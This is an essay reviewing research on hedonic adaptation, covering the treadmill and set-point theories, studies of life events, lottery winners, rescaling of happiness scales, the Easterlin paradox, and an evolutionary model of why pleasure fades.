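Habituation is the weakening of a response to a constant or repeated stimulus, as when people stop noticing a perfume after a few minutes. Contrast with a peak experience can make ordinary pleasures seem poorer, so the chemist may find a routine success dull after the day of her discovery. Her aspirations may also rise, so that a laboratory that once exceeded her hopes now only meets them. Or her attention may move elsewhere, so that she rarely thinks about the laboratory, though she would still enjoy it if she did.

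These processes have different consequences. A break should restore a pleasure that has faded through habituation. After a peak experience, contrast reduces people's pleasure in other things. If the chemist's aspirations have risen, she would be miserable back in her old laboratory even though the new one no longer delights her. If she has merely stopped paying attention to the new laboratory, her delight should return whenever she shows a visitor round.

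Psychologists disagree about how broadly to define hedonic adaptation, as Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*. Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein include any process that makes a given stimulus feel less intense, while others include only a change in the standard by which people judge it. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which people report how satisfied they are but not why, so it seldom shows which process is responsible.

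### The treadmill and the set point

In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell borrowed an idea from the psychology of perception. Harry Helson had argued that people judge a weight against an average of the weights they have lifted before, so a suitcase feels light to someone who has spent a week moving pianos. Brickman and Campbell thought people judged their fortunes the same way, against their own past, other parts of their lives and the fortunes of people they know. Each improvement raises the standard for the next, so people need constant improvement just to stay satisfied. Brickman and Campbell called this the hedonic treadmill. They inferred that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", and that the only way to escape the treadmill was to stop evaluating things altogether.

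If they were right, people should feel neutral on average. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) point out in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* that most people feel better than that. In an international survey, 80% of respondents said they were very or quite happy. Later theorists therefore proposed that each person returns to a set point, a level of happiness that is usually above neutral and differs from person to person.

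The best-known evidence for set points came from twins. In 1996 David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated that genes account for 80% of the differences between people in the stable part of their happiness, and suggested that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller. Most estimates for wellbeing reported on a single occasion are lower, between 30% and 40%. Even a high figure doesn't show that someone's level is fixed. Height is strongly heritable, yet in many countries people are much taller than their great-grandparents because they ate better as children.

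Repeated surveys of the same people over many years show that happiness is only moderately stable. Luhmann and Intelisano report that ratings of a person's wellbeing many years apart correlate at about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for personality. In a 17-year German survey, 24% of people were significantly more or less satisfied in the last five years than in the first five, and 9% had changed by about two standard deviations or more. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is usually considered large. Most people therefore have something like a set point, but a sizeable minority move away from theirs and stay away for years.

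### Lottery winners and accident victims

Much of the hedonic treadmill's fame comes from one small study. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery winners and accident victims*, interviewed 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday activities such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast, with an average rating of 3.33, compared with 3.82 for the controls.

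The accident victims in the study were significantly less happy than the lottery winners or the controls, though people often cite it as proof that lottery winners and paraplegics end up equally happy. Diener and colleagues calculated that the victims were about 0.75 standard deviations below the controls, which most psychologists would consider a large gap. The mistake probably arose because Brickman and his colleagues emphasised that the victims' average was above the middle of the scale and higher than one might have expected. But this shows only that outsiders overestimate how bad paralysis will be, not that the victims had got over it.

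The winners were not significantly happier than the controls, but each group had only 22 people, and a comparison of that size will fail to detect a real difference of half a standard deviation more often than not.

Even with thousands of participants, the design could not have shown adaptation, because adaptation is the fading of a reaction over time and the researchers interviewed each person only once. The winners might have been elated for a month, or never elated at all. They might also have been less happy than the controls before they won. Only about half of the winners approached agreed to an interview, and an even smaller share of the controls did, so the participants may not have been typical. A second study in the same paper found no sign that people who buy lottery tickets differ from people who don't in ways that would explain the results, but this is much weaker evidence than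 a measure of the winners' earlier happiness would have been.

The finding about everyday pleasures is more interesting. The lottery winners may have enjoyed them less because breakfast seemed dull compared with winning a fortune. But a big win can also disrupt people's work and friendships, which might have the same effect. The accident victims did not enjoy small pleasures more. They compared their present lives with a past they idealised, which did not make them happier in the present.

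### Marriage

To find out whether people adapt, researchers need to measure their happiness before an event and for years afterwards. They can't assign people to marry or lose their jobs, so they use large national surveys and wait for these things to happen. One German survey has questioned thousands of people every year since 1984.

*Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2003) used 15 years of data from this survey, covering more than 24,000 people. On average, people became more satisfied around the time they married and returned to their earlier level within a couple of years. But individuals varied widely. Those who reacted most positively to marriage were still above their earlier level many years later, while others ended up less satisfied than before they married. People who had been less satisfied beforehand tended to gain more,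 perhaps because they had had fewer close relationships.

A return to the earlier level can also hide a lasting benefit. In 2012 Stevie Yap, Ivana Anusic and Richard Lucas compared people who married with similar people who stayed single. Both groups' satisfaction declined over the years, but the married people stayed more satisfied than the single people. Suppose, for illustration, that single people drop from 7.5 to 7.2 while people who marry rise to 7.8 and then return to 7.5. Someone who looked only at the married people would conclude that the benefit had vanished, even though married people are still 0.3 points above single people.

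The wedding may also be the wrong event to study. *Life Events and Life Satisfaction* (Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues, 2025) analysed a series of events together, using data from 40,121 Germans, and found that finding a new partner, moving in together and marrying all raised life satisfaction. *Happiness and life events* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the increases began before each event, peaked around it and then diminished. A couple who marry after five years together have already had much of the benefit of each other's company, so comparing their satisfaction after the wedding with their satisfaction a year or two before measures only what the wedding added to the relationship.

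### Bereavement

The death of a partner causes one of the largest drops in wellbeing that researchers have recorded. In the earlier German data, widowed people took about eight years to recover almost completely. More recent work suggests that recovery is faster. Asselmann and Specht (2022), in *Dramatic Effects but Fast Adaptation*, studied 989 people who had lost a partner and 276 who had lost a child. In the first year, their wellbeing fell by more than one standard deviation. Five years after the death, they were on average about as satisfied, happy and sad as they had been five years before it.

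A real historical change may explain part of the discrepancy. Ghose, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *How Spousal Bereavement Shapes Life Satisfaction*, followed 2,042 people widowed at an average age of about 66, and found that those widowed in the 2000s and 2010s recovered faster than those widowed in the 1980s and 1990s. The improvement was about 0.1 standard deviations per decade, which is too small to explain the whole discrepancy.

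The choice of baseline also matters. Satisfaction often begins to fall well before a partner's death, presumably because many people spend the last years of a marriage nursing a sick partner. A widow may be as satisfied as she was in the year before her husband died and still be much less satisfied than when he was well. Asselmann and Specht's baseline of five years before the death reduces this problem. Their result is also an average, so it is compatible with some parents never recovering from the death of a child.

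### Divorce, unemployment and disability

Researchers disagree more about divorce. Diener and colleagues report that it lowers life satisfaction for a long time. Using twenty years of the same German survey, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) could not rule out complete adaptation to divorce, marriage, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off. This doesn't show that people adapted completely, but the difference is still awkward because Diener and Lucas worked on both papers.

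How well people appear to adapt to divorce may depend heavily on which earlier period their satisfaction is compared with. People often spend the last year or two before a divorce in a miserable marriage or already living apart, so they can easily become more satisfied than they were then. When Krämer and colleagues counted separation and divorce as different events, separation clearly lowered satisfaction, while the effect of divorce was unclear, so the worst is probably over by the time a court ends the marriage.

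The results for unemployment also depend on whether one counts being laid off or being unemployed. Clark and his colleagues found little adaptation to unemployment among men, although they couldn't rule out complete adaptation to being laid off. These findings are compatible because a layoff happens on one day and many people soon find other work, while unemployment can last for years. More surprisingly, the earlier German studies found that people were still less satisfied after finding new jobs than they had been before becoming unemployed.

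Krämer told Dolan that his team had found only small and temporary decreases after unemployment. Unemployment had hurt people more in the 1990s and early 2000s, when it was much more common in Germany and new jobs were presumably harder to find. This suggests that some apparent adaptation to unemployment is due to people returning to work.

If people habituated to bad events, the second should hurt less than the first. *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, another analysis of the German survey, compared people's first and later experiences of the same kind of event. People were more satisfied at their second divorce than at their first, which fits habituation. But repeated unemployment made people less satisfied each time, which psychologists call sensitisation. A second divorce may hurt less because it ends a shorter marriage, while people who have lost several jobs have good reason to worry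 about losing another.

Disability provides the strongest evidence against the treadmill. Lucas used two national surveys to follow people for an average of seven years before they became disabled and seven years after. Their satisfaction dropped and hardly recovered. Among those whom doctors certified as completely disabled, satisfaction was 1.20 standard deviations below its earlier level, a larger difference than that between the accident victims and controls in the 1978 study.

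People can still feel happy after severe injuries, though. In 1982 Roxane Silver reported that people with spinal cord injuries felt strong negative emotions a week after their accidents, but that two months later happiness was their strongest emotion. They could still have been much less happy than before their accidents, even if they were happy more often than sad.

### How people feel and how they rate their lives

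Nearly all of these results concern life satisfaction, whereas a hedonist wants to know how people feel. To compare the two, Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined data on 65,911 people from 188 publications. Across eight family and work events, they found that life satisfaction and affect can change at different rates. After the birth of a child, they change in different directions.

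Reviewers have summarised the meta-analysis differently. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites it as evidence that well-being fell lastingly after divorce, unemployment and the death of a spouse, and that gains from marriage and childbirth didn't last. Luhmann's own later chapter with Intelisano also reports a lasting decline after unemployment, but concludes that people usually adapt to divorce within a few years and to bereavement more slowly.

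Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing*, measured both kinds of wellbeing in one large Australian survey, whereas a meta-analysis has to compare different people in different studies. They compared people with themselves at different times, from two years before an event to four years after, and adjusted for other events around the same time. Their measure of affect combined questions about mood, such as how often people had been happy or down in the dumps, with questions about energy.

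| Event | Life satisfaction | Affect |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Rose overall | No overall change |
| Birth of a child | Rose overall | No overall change |
| Retirement | Rose, and the gain lasted | No overall change |
| Large financial gain | Rose, and the gain lasted | Little overall change, and any gain gone within two years |
| Death of a partner or child | Fell sharply, but the effect faded by about two years | Fell sharply, but the effect faded by about two years |
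| Separation | Fell and did not recover | Fell less, but did not recover |
| Serious injury or illness | Fell and did not recover | Fell and did not recover |
| Large financial loss | Fell and did not recover | Fell and did not recover |

None of the eighteen events compared improved both life satisfaction and affect overall. Any improvement in affect after a good event disappeared within two years. Promotion had little effect on either measure. A hedonist should find these results more discouraging than a desire theorist would, because marriage, children and retirement seem to have given people more of what they wanted without making them feel much better.

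This conclusion needs some caution. People answered the questions about affect once a year, so the survey could easily have missed pleasures that came and went between interviews. The measure also mixes happiness with tiredness, so new parents might be happier than before but so tired that their overall score stays the same.

The two measures also diverge after unemployment. *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* reports that becoming unemployed had no immediate effect on people's feelings, and that their wellbeing changed little over the next few months. One reason may be that work takes up time people would rather spend on other things. In 2010 Andreas Knabe and his colleagues found that unemployed Germans were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs and felt worse while doing the same activities. But they spent more of the day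 on activities they enjoyed, so their average mood was about as good. If that is right, someone's mood could have little to recover from after they lose their job, even if they stay dissatisfied with being unemployed for years.

### Lottery wins since 1978

Winning a lottery is the closest thing to an experiment among major life events, because chance decides who wins. Researchers have since made much better use of this randomness than in the 1978 study, though their results vary. Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald (2007) found that British people who had won between £1,000 and £120,000 had better mental health two years later. Peter Kuhn and his colleagues (2011) studied a Dutch lottery that gives prizes to whole postcodes, and found that winners were no happier six months afterwards.

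In the largest of these studies, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players much longer after the draw, between 5 and 22 years later. They compared players only within groups in which chance alone had determined the size of each person's prize. They published their analysis plan before they saw any answers, and their invitation letter didn't mention lotteries, so the winners had no particular reason to think about their money. About 69% of the people they contacted responded, including 3,362 players who had won $277 million in total.

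Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, and the effect was no smaller among people who had won long ago. Satisfaction with their finances seemed to account for much of the effect. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, $1 million would raise life satisfaction by 0.37 standard deviations. A study with 22 winners and 22 controls would fail to detect an effect of that size about three times out of four, so the Swedish results are compatible with those of 1978.

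The effects on happiness and on an index of mental health were significantly smaller, and Lindqvist and his colleagues could not distinguish them from zero. Both effects were about a third of what one would predict from comparing people with higher and lower incomes. This fits the Australian finding that a financial gain improves people's view of their lives more than their mood. But the happiness question asked people how happy they were "all things considered", which also invites an overall judgment, so the study did not directly record how the winners felt from day to day.

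The survey also can't show how elated the winners were at first, because nobody in it had won less than five years before. Their satisfaction might have risen by three times as much in the first year, then fallen and levelled off. The results rule out the possibility that people eventually adapt completely, at least in their life satisfaction, but not that they adapt partially.

### Songs, pictures and possessions

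Laboratory experiments can separate processes that surveys combine, though only over minutes or weeks. Karl Szpunar, Glenn Schellenberg and Patricia Pliner (2004) played people pieces of music, some more often than others. People who listened closely to real music liked it more over the first few hearings and then less. When the music was only in the background, people liked it more the more often they had heard it. Repetition therefore does not always reduce pleasure, and sometimes people need it before they can enjoy something at all.

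If habituation causes the decline, an interruption should restore some of the enjoyment. Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis (2008) found that people enjoyed listening to a song or sitting in a massage chair more when they were interrupted than when they had no break. Breaks also made unpleasant noises more annoying. People expected the opposite, and chose breaks from the noises but not from the pleasures.

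Thinking can also restore a pleasure that has faded. Jeff Galak, Joseph Redden and Justin Kruger (2009) found that people who had grown tired of something recovered more of their enjoyment if they recalled the variety of other things they had consumed since. Someone who is sick of a song, for example, might enjoy it more after recalling other musicians she has listened to since. Neither the song nor her hearing has changed, so her boredom must have depended partly on what she compared the song with or on how repetitive it seemed.

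One part of a person's response to emotional pictures can fade while another continues. Maurizio Codispoti, Vera Ferrari and Margaret Bradley (2006) showed people the same pictures over and over. The viewers' heart rate and skin soon stopped reacting, but their brains still responded more strongly to emotional pictures than to neutral ones. These measures track arousal and attention rather than pleasure, so they don't show whether the viewers still liked the pictures.

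How quickly people adapt to a possession depends partly on what it means to them. Yang Yang and Jeff Galak (2015) found that people's happiness with an object declined more slowly if it had sentimental value, such as by reminding them of someone they loved. A mug from a grandmother can look and feel the same as one from a shop, so habituation to a sensation does not easily explain this. Leonardo Nicolao, Julie Irwin and Joseph Goodman (2009) found that people also adapted more slowly to experiences they had bought than to objects. Good experiences were therefore a better purchase than good objects, but bad experiences were a worse purchase than bad objects.

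Variety seems to slow adaptation as well. If someone spends a pay rise entirely on dinners at the same restaurant, the dinners soon become ordinary, and she may start to find other restaurants disappointing. If she spends it on many different things and makes an effort to appreciate them, both effects should happen more slowly. Luhmann and Intelisano report that a short study of people who had experienced a good change in their lives gave this idea some initial support.

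People may nevertheless overestimate how quickly they will get bored. Ed O'Brien (2019) had people visit an exhibition, watch a film or play a game, and then asked some to repeat it and others to predict how they would feel if they did. Those who repeated it often enjoyed it less than they had initially, but more than the others predicted, partly because they noticed things they had missed the first time.

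### Which objects people adapt to

People adapt most quickly and fully to things that stay the same and that they can stop noticing. The pleasure of a repeated song can fade within an hour, and the lift in mood from a wedding or a windfall seems to disappear within about two years. Recovery from the death of a partner takes two to eight years on average. Separation and unemployment can reduce life satisfaction for even longer, and people with severe disabilities may hardly recover.

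Attention explains much of this pattern. The economist Richard Thaler and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that people adapt to a circumstance when it stops drawing their attention, and Wilson and Gilbert added that events keep drawing attention until people can explain them. A new house draws less attention as it becomes familiar, but chronic pain keeps interrupting whatever a person is doing. But Diener and colleagues noted in 2006 that nobody had tested these theories rigorously. Attention alone also doesn't explain why some people who lose a job remain less satisfied after finding another.

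A disability brings new pains and obstacles every week, so someone who stays unhappy may be reacting to fresh troubles rather than failing to get used to an old one. A wedding lasts only a day, so comparing the two is not a fair test of whether bad things affect happiness for longer than good things. Researchers have seldom studied good conditions that continue to bring new pleasures, such as a close friendship or absorbing work, in the same way. A friendship may give pleasure for longer than a new car does because a friend keeps saying and doing new things.

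Wealth is the best-studied exception. It is an exception because lottery winners can keep spending the money on different things. Its effect on life satisfaction shows no sign of fading after two decades, but its effect on how people feel is small. Nobody measured the Swedish winners' moods in the months after the draw, so it isn't clear whether an early pleasure wore off or the money never brought them much pleasure.

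## Whether feelings adapt or only the reports of them

Nearly all the evidence on adaptation consists of ratings that people gave in surveys. Suppose the chemist rates her life 7 out of 10, moves into her new laboratory and rates it 8, and is back to 7 by the end of the year. Her extra pleasure may have worn off, as the treadmill account implies. Or she may still feel as good as she did when she answered 8, but now rate that feeling 7 because visiting some very well-equipped institutes has raised her idea of what a 10 would be. This is rescaling, a change over time in what a given number on a happiness scale means to the person answering.

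Happiness scales have no units, so people can easily change what their answers mean. Many surveys use a ladder on which 0 is the worst possible life and 10 is "the best possible life for you", and what people think possible depends on when and where they live. The scale also stops at 10, so someone who answers 9 at the age of thirty has only one step left to report any later improvement in her life, unless she changes what the steps mean.

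The scales people use to rate themselves can shift. Tongans who want to live in New Zealand can enter a lottery for visas, and the winners usually earn more after moving. In 2015 Steven Stillman and colleagues found that these migrants placed themselves no higher than unsuccessful applicants on a ten-step ladder from the poorest people to the richest. Yet when the migrants rated where they had stood in Tonga, they chose a point 0.75 steps lower on average. Their idea of "rich" had risen along with their incomes. Researchers can check ratings like these against actual income, but they have no such check for feelings.

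### Two accounts of the same answer

Prati and Senik (2026) express the difference in two formulas in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* Let c be a person's circumstances, such as income, and c̄ the circumstances she aspires to. Her underlying satisfaction is h, and the reporting function f turns it into a survey answer, LS.

- Treadmill: LS = f(h(c, c̄))
- Rescaling: LS = f(h(c), c̄)

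On the treadmill account, higher aspirations reduce the satisfaction itself. Economists would say the person's utility function has changed. Under rescaling, higher aspirations change only the reporting function, so she is more satisfied than before but needs more satisfaction to give the same rating.

In the simplest version, LS = (h − k)/d, where k is the level of satisfaction that now gets a 0 and d is how much the scale has stretched. At the start, k is 0 and d is 1. Suppose a man's income doubles over twenty years and he answers 7 both times. At least three histories fit his answers:

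| | Satisfaction at the start | Satisfaction after 20 years | Change in the scale | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treadmill | 7 | 7 | None | 7 |
| Rescaling by stretching | 7 | 10.5 | Each step is 1.5 times as big | 10.5 ÷ 1.5 = 7 |
| Rescaling by shifting | 7 | 9 | Each answer stands for 2 points more | 9 − 2 = 7 |

The man's satisfaction can reach 10.5 on his old scale because 10 was only the best life he could imagine at the time. A hedonist would want to know whether his feelings adapted or only his reports of them did, but she can't tell from his two answers.

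### The Easterlin paradox

The same ambiguity affects a long dispute about economic growth. At any given time, richer people tend to be happier than poorer people in the same country, and people in richer countries tend to be happier than people in poorer ones. But in 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that average happiness in the United States had not risen with national income. This contrast is called the Easterlin paradox. He explained it by the hedonic treadmill and by people comparing themselves with one another, so that nobody becomes happier when everyone gets richer together.

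Some economists, notably Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, deny that there is a paradox because they think happiness has risen with income. A comment on the forum post *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* summarises two common objections, that the questions in Japan's surveys changed over the years and that most Americans gained little from growth because inequality was rising. Easterlin and his colleague Kelsey O'Connor answer that the critics look at too short a period. *It's not the economy, stupid!* (2014) points out that trends also differ greatly between countries. Even those who accept the paradox disagree about where it holds. Prati and Senik count China as an exception, while Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, lists it among the countries with flat scores.

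Easterlin also noticed that people usually say they were less happy five years ago, even though surveys from five years ago show about the same average as today's. He thought that people remember what they had, not how they felt, and judge it by their present aspirations. If rescaling is the explanation, they remember the feeling well enough but rate it on their present scale.

### Comparing memories with old answers

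Prati and Senik use this second puzzle to estimate how far the scale has moved. In 1959 Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964 another sample rated their present lives at 6.81 on average and their lives five years earlier at 5.92. If people remember their satisfaction correctly, 5.92 on the 1964 scale represents the same satisfaction as 6.58 on the 1959 scale.

Prati and Senik also estimated the error in people's memories. They asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to rate how their lives had been two weeks before. The remembered ratings were 0.12 points too low on average. Adding this to 5.92 gives 6.04. If the scale has only stretched, each step was 6.58 ÷ 6.04, or about 1.09, times as big in 1964 as in 1959, and the 6.81 of 1964 would have been about 7.4 on the older scale.

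They applied this method to 19 American surveys from 1959 to 2008, grouped into five-year periods. The reported averages rose from 6.58 to 7.28, but the increases came when the data source changed, and no single source showed a clear trend. National income per person almost tripled. If the scale only stretched, the corrected average reached 17.2 by the end, about two and a half times its original level. Satisfaction roughly doubled if the scale only shifted.

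These figures are so large because the stretching compounds: a stretch of about 10% every five years, repeated nine times, makes each step 2.4 times as big. A small error in the memory correction compounds too. Prati and Senik found that satisfaction still rose if they assumed a memory error five times as large. But people's present ratings were on average only 0.74 points above their remembered ones, so if the scale shifted without stretching, an error of about that size would cancel the rise.

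It is hard to say whether the true error is that large. Prati and Senik measured it over two weeks and assumed that it stays the same over five years. In support, they found that 557 British people made the same average error in recalling their income from one year ago as from two years ago. But remembering an income bracket is quite different from remembering how satisfied one was. *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2020), their own earlier study of more than 50,000 Europeans, treated gaps between people's memories and their old answers as mistakes of memory. Happy people remembered more improvement than their old answers showed, and unhappy people exaggerated how much their lives had got worse. If memory errors depend on how people feel now, a single correction for everyone will be wrong for many of them.

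### Pandemic, war and children

The correction can also lower the scores. In France and Germany, people reported unusually high satisfaction in 2020, when the pandemic kept them at home. Germans who looked back in 2022 remembered 2020 as worse than the years before it. In France, the remembered ratings implied that the scale had shrunk by 3% in 2020 or shifted down by 0.23 points. After correction, satisfaction fell in both countries.

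Ukrainians gave the same average satisfaction rating in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But in 2023 they remembered 2018 as much better, and the corrected average fell by about two points. This is probably the most persuasive case for rescaling, because it is hard to believe that the war left people as satisfied as before. Still, the interviewers may have missed many of those who suffered most, and people at war may idealise peacetime, as the accident victims in the 1978 study idealised their lives before the accident.

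Childbirth is a less secure example. In German data from the 1980s, reported satisfaction fell by 0.15 points after a birth. Correcting for a stretched scale turns this into a gain of 0.20, while correcting for a shifted scale gives a gain of only 0.05, which may be due to chance. Assuming a larger memory error shrinks the gain and can turn it into a loss. Parents may also underrate the year before the birth because they want to believe that their lives have improved.

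That worry applies to individual scores generally. Prati and Senik found that events such as marriage and unemployment explained 1.5 to 2 times as much of the change in corrected scores as in uncorrected ones. But if the scale only shifts, the corrected change is essentially a person's present rating minus her remembered one. Someone who assumes that her promotion made her happier will remember last year as worse, and the corrected score will then seem to reflect the promotion better.

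Prati and Senik admit that adaptation and rescaling are "observationally equivalent". They also asked Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed in five years, and 42% said it had risen. This fits rescaling, but Easterlin's treadmill also depends on rising aspirations. The uncorrected scores are accurate only if nobody rescales, and the corrected ones only if nobody adapts. Prati and Senik consider both assumptions implausibly extreme. They conclude only that satisfaction probably rose by more than the raw scores show, not that Americans became more than twice as happy.

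### Life events on a stretched scale

Harrison's method tests whether the happiness scale has stretched without relying on memory. A table measures fewer units on a stretched ruler. Similarly, if the happiness scale has stretched, losing a job should lower people's scores by less than it used to, even if it hurts just as much.

Harrison tested this with about 650,000 observations from the German survey, collected from 1991 to 2022. The analysis covered five events: the death of a partner, separation, unemployment, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. The immediate effect of unemployment fell from roughly 0.6 points to 0.3. The effects of new relationships and moving in together also shrank, though the evidence for new relationships was weaker. The effects of separation and a partner's death showed no clear change. The average effect across the five events, with more weight on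 the more precise estimates, fell by about 35%.

If the events mattered as much to people in 2022 as in 1991, each step on the scale must now be 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5, times as big. Germany's recent average of 7.4 would then be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. This calculation also assumes that a 0 still means what it did then. Harrison's method can't detect a shift of the whole scale, just as moving a ruler along a table doesn't change the table's measured length. If the scale has also shifted down by about four points, Germans may be no happier than before.

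If the reporting scale had stretched, all five effects should have shrunk in the same proportion. Two did not clearly shrink, but the imprecision of the estimates weakens this evidence against stretching. For bereavement, the data are compatible with anything from a 47% fall in the effect to a 72% rise.

It is harder to rule out that some events really affect people less now. Losing a job may be less frightening when other jobs are plentiful, and moving in together may be less of a milestone than it was in 1991. Harrison allowed for people's ages and for how common each event was in their region, and the average effect still fell. He thinks it would be a coincidence if good and bad events had all come to affect people less for separate reasons. The coincidence would not be very great, though, because there are only three clear or possible declines, and two of them are about relationships.

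Harrison's explanation is that people stretch the scale because prosperity raises their aspirations. If so, controlling for income should remove much of the decline, but he reports that it removed none. Either people stretch the scale for some other reason, or the effects are shrinking for a reason other than stretching.

### How people space the numbers

Both corrections assume that the steps on the scale are about equal at any one time. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tested this by asking 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then move the numbers along a line to show how far apart they had meant them to be. The average was about 0.17 on an index where 0 means equal spacing and 1 means a single gap takes up the whole line. About a third of those who passed the comprehension checks said they had wanted the gaps to be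 equal.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. With unevenness of that size, about a quarter of the estimates could change sign, but hardly any of the statistically significant main findings could. The relative sizes of effects, such as how much extra income would make up for unemployment, were much less reliable. One can therefore be fairly confident that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but less confident about a figure such as 35%. The tests also don't show whether a step on the scale means the same now as it did thirty years ago, which is what the rescaling dispute is about.

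Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger argued in 2006 that rescaling should distort reports of life satisfaction but not of affect. They found that people's circumstances had similar effects on both, and concluded that there was little evidence of rescaling. In the Australian survey, good events raised affect less than life satisfaction. If people still felt the pleasure but were rating their lives by a stricter standard, affect should have risen more. Questions about mood can be vague too, but "how often have you been happy?" is harder to reinterpret than a ladder of possible lives.

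### The argument from adaptation

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue against judging people's wellbeing by how satisfied they are. Applied to hedonism, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who are used to severe deprivation often report that they are content.
2. These people are not well off.
3. Therefore contentment is not wellbeing.

The conclusion follows only if people who report contentment really are content. A farm labourer who has often gone hungry might think the best possible life is a year of full meals, and rate her own life 7. If each step on her scale is half as big as on her landlord's, and both scales start from the same point, her 7 is only 3.5 on his. A hedonist can then agree that she is badly off, because she feels much worse than her answer suggests.

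*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* (Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues, 2022) mentions a distinction between objections about what is valuable and objections about what researchers can know. Rescaling weakens Sen's argument as an objection to hedonism but strengthens it as an objection to surveys. A government that helped the people with the lowest scores would pass over the labourer. Sen's preference for more objective measures then makes sense even to a hedonist, since hunger and illness may be better signs of how the labourer feels than the number she gives.

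The hedonist can also distinguish contentment from pleasure. The labourer may be satisfied with her life because she expects little from it, and still spend most of her days tired and in pain. Lower expectations can make her want only what she has without easing her pain. This adaptation is a bigger problem for desire theories than for hedonism. Deprivation also shortens lives, and the pleasures people miss by dying early count as a loss in Bentham's sum.

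A critic can remove all these complications by changing the example. Suppose a servant's upbringing has taught her to want nothing beyond the house she works in. She is healthy and well fed, and over a long life she feels as much pleasure as her employer. Many people would still say that she has missed a great deal. The hedonist has to say that the servant's life is as good for her as the employer's is for him. The hedonist can add that it was wrong to bring anyone up like this, and that most people treated this way are miserable. Feldman's truth-adjusted theory gives the critic no reason to count the servant's pleasure for less, because she need not be mistaken about anything.

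But once the critic has stipulated what the servant feels, evidence about adaptation no longer matters. The example is then a thought experiment like the one about the woman with false friends, and people who thought that friendship matters only for the pleasure it brings will probably say the same about freedom. The hedonist must also apply rescaling consistently. If the labourer who reports a 7 may be miserable, a lottery winner who reports a 7 may be delighted, and surveys are then weak evidence that money fails to make people happy.

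### Disability

The critic's second premise is harder to defend in the case of disability. Nearly everyone agrees that the hungry labourer is badly off. But when disabled people say that their lives are good, those who disagree often have no experience of living with a disability. A critic who assumes that disabled people have merely lowered their standards dismisses the people who know most about the matter.

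There is some evidence that people use the scale differently after a serious injury. Prati and Senik cite studies in which people with spinal cord injuries changed how they rated their quality of life over the following years. Kahneman suggested in 1999 that people who seem to adapt to such injuries may be judging their lives by a more modest standard. If so, the lasting drop in satisfaction that Lucas found after severe disability understates how much worse people feel.

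People can also adapt without lowering their standards. Klausen and colleagues argue that psychologists have modelled hedonic adaptation too closely on the way the senses get used to light or noise. People also cope by changing what they do, with help from others. Someone who moves to an accessible flat, retrains for another job and finds new friends has changed her life as well as her view of it. Her rating of 7 may reflect as much pleasure as anyone else's 7.

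A hedonist can accept this without deciding whether being able to walk is good in itself, because hedonism is concerned only with how the woman feels. A critic who trusts the disabled woman but not the servant has to explain the difference. The critic might answer that a woman who became disabled at thirty has known both kinds of life, whereas the servant has known only one. But this would also be a reason to discount the testimony of someone blind from birth, who may be just as happy.

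## Why a reward signal might be built to adapt

If people's feelings adapt, and not just their ratings, we can ask what good this does them. The chemist's laboratory is as useful in December as it was in March, yet she no longer enjoys it. One answer is that pleasure evolved to help people choose what to do next, and does this better if it fades.

### A scale with limited room

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker made this answer precise in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005), which compares evolution to an employer who can't watch a worker but can decide which results earn a bonus. The worker is a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit, and her bonus is happiness. She knows more about the trees around her than any inherited rule could specify, so it is better for her to choose a tree herself and feel good or bad depending on the harvest.

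A person's happiness has a maximum and a minimum because a brain has only so many neurons. She also can't tell two options apart if the happiness she expects from them is too similar. If either limit were absent, adaptation would be unnecessary.

Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 1 and she can't notice differences smaller than 0.05. If the scale covers harvests from 0 to 100 pieces of fruit evenly, each piece adds 0.01, so a tree with 52 pieces and a tree with 54 feel the same to her. If the scale covers only harvests from 50 to 60, each piece adds 0.1 and she can easily tell which tree is better. But if she then moves to a valley where every tree has at least 80 pieces, she will be as happy as possible whichever she picks, so her happiness won't help her choose. The sensitive part of the scale has to move when the harvests available to her change, much as the pupil of an eye widens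 in the dark.

Rayo and Becker prove that the best signal is even more concentrated, giving full happiness for any harvest at or above a threshold and none below it. This works because harvests depend partly on luck. Suppose they vary around each tree's average with a standard deviation of 5, and the threshold is 54. A tree that averages 54 will reach the threshold half the time and one that averages 52 about 34% of the time, which is a noticeable difference. In the richer valley, trees that average 80 and 82 would both reach it almost every time. The threshold should therefore sit at the harvest she can expect if she chooses well. Real feelings vary by degree, and Rayo and Becker get a smoother curve if they assume that extreme happiness or unhappiness has a drawback.

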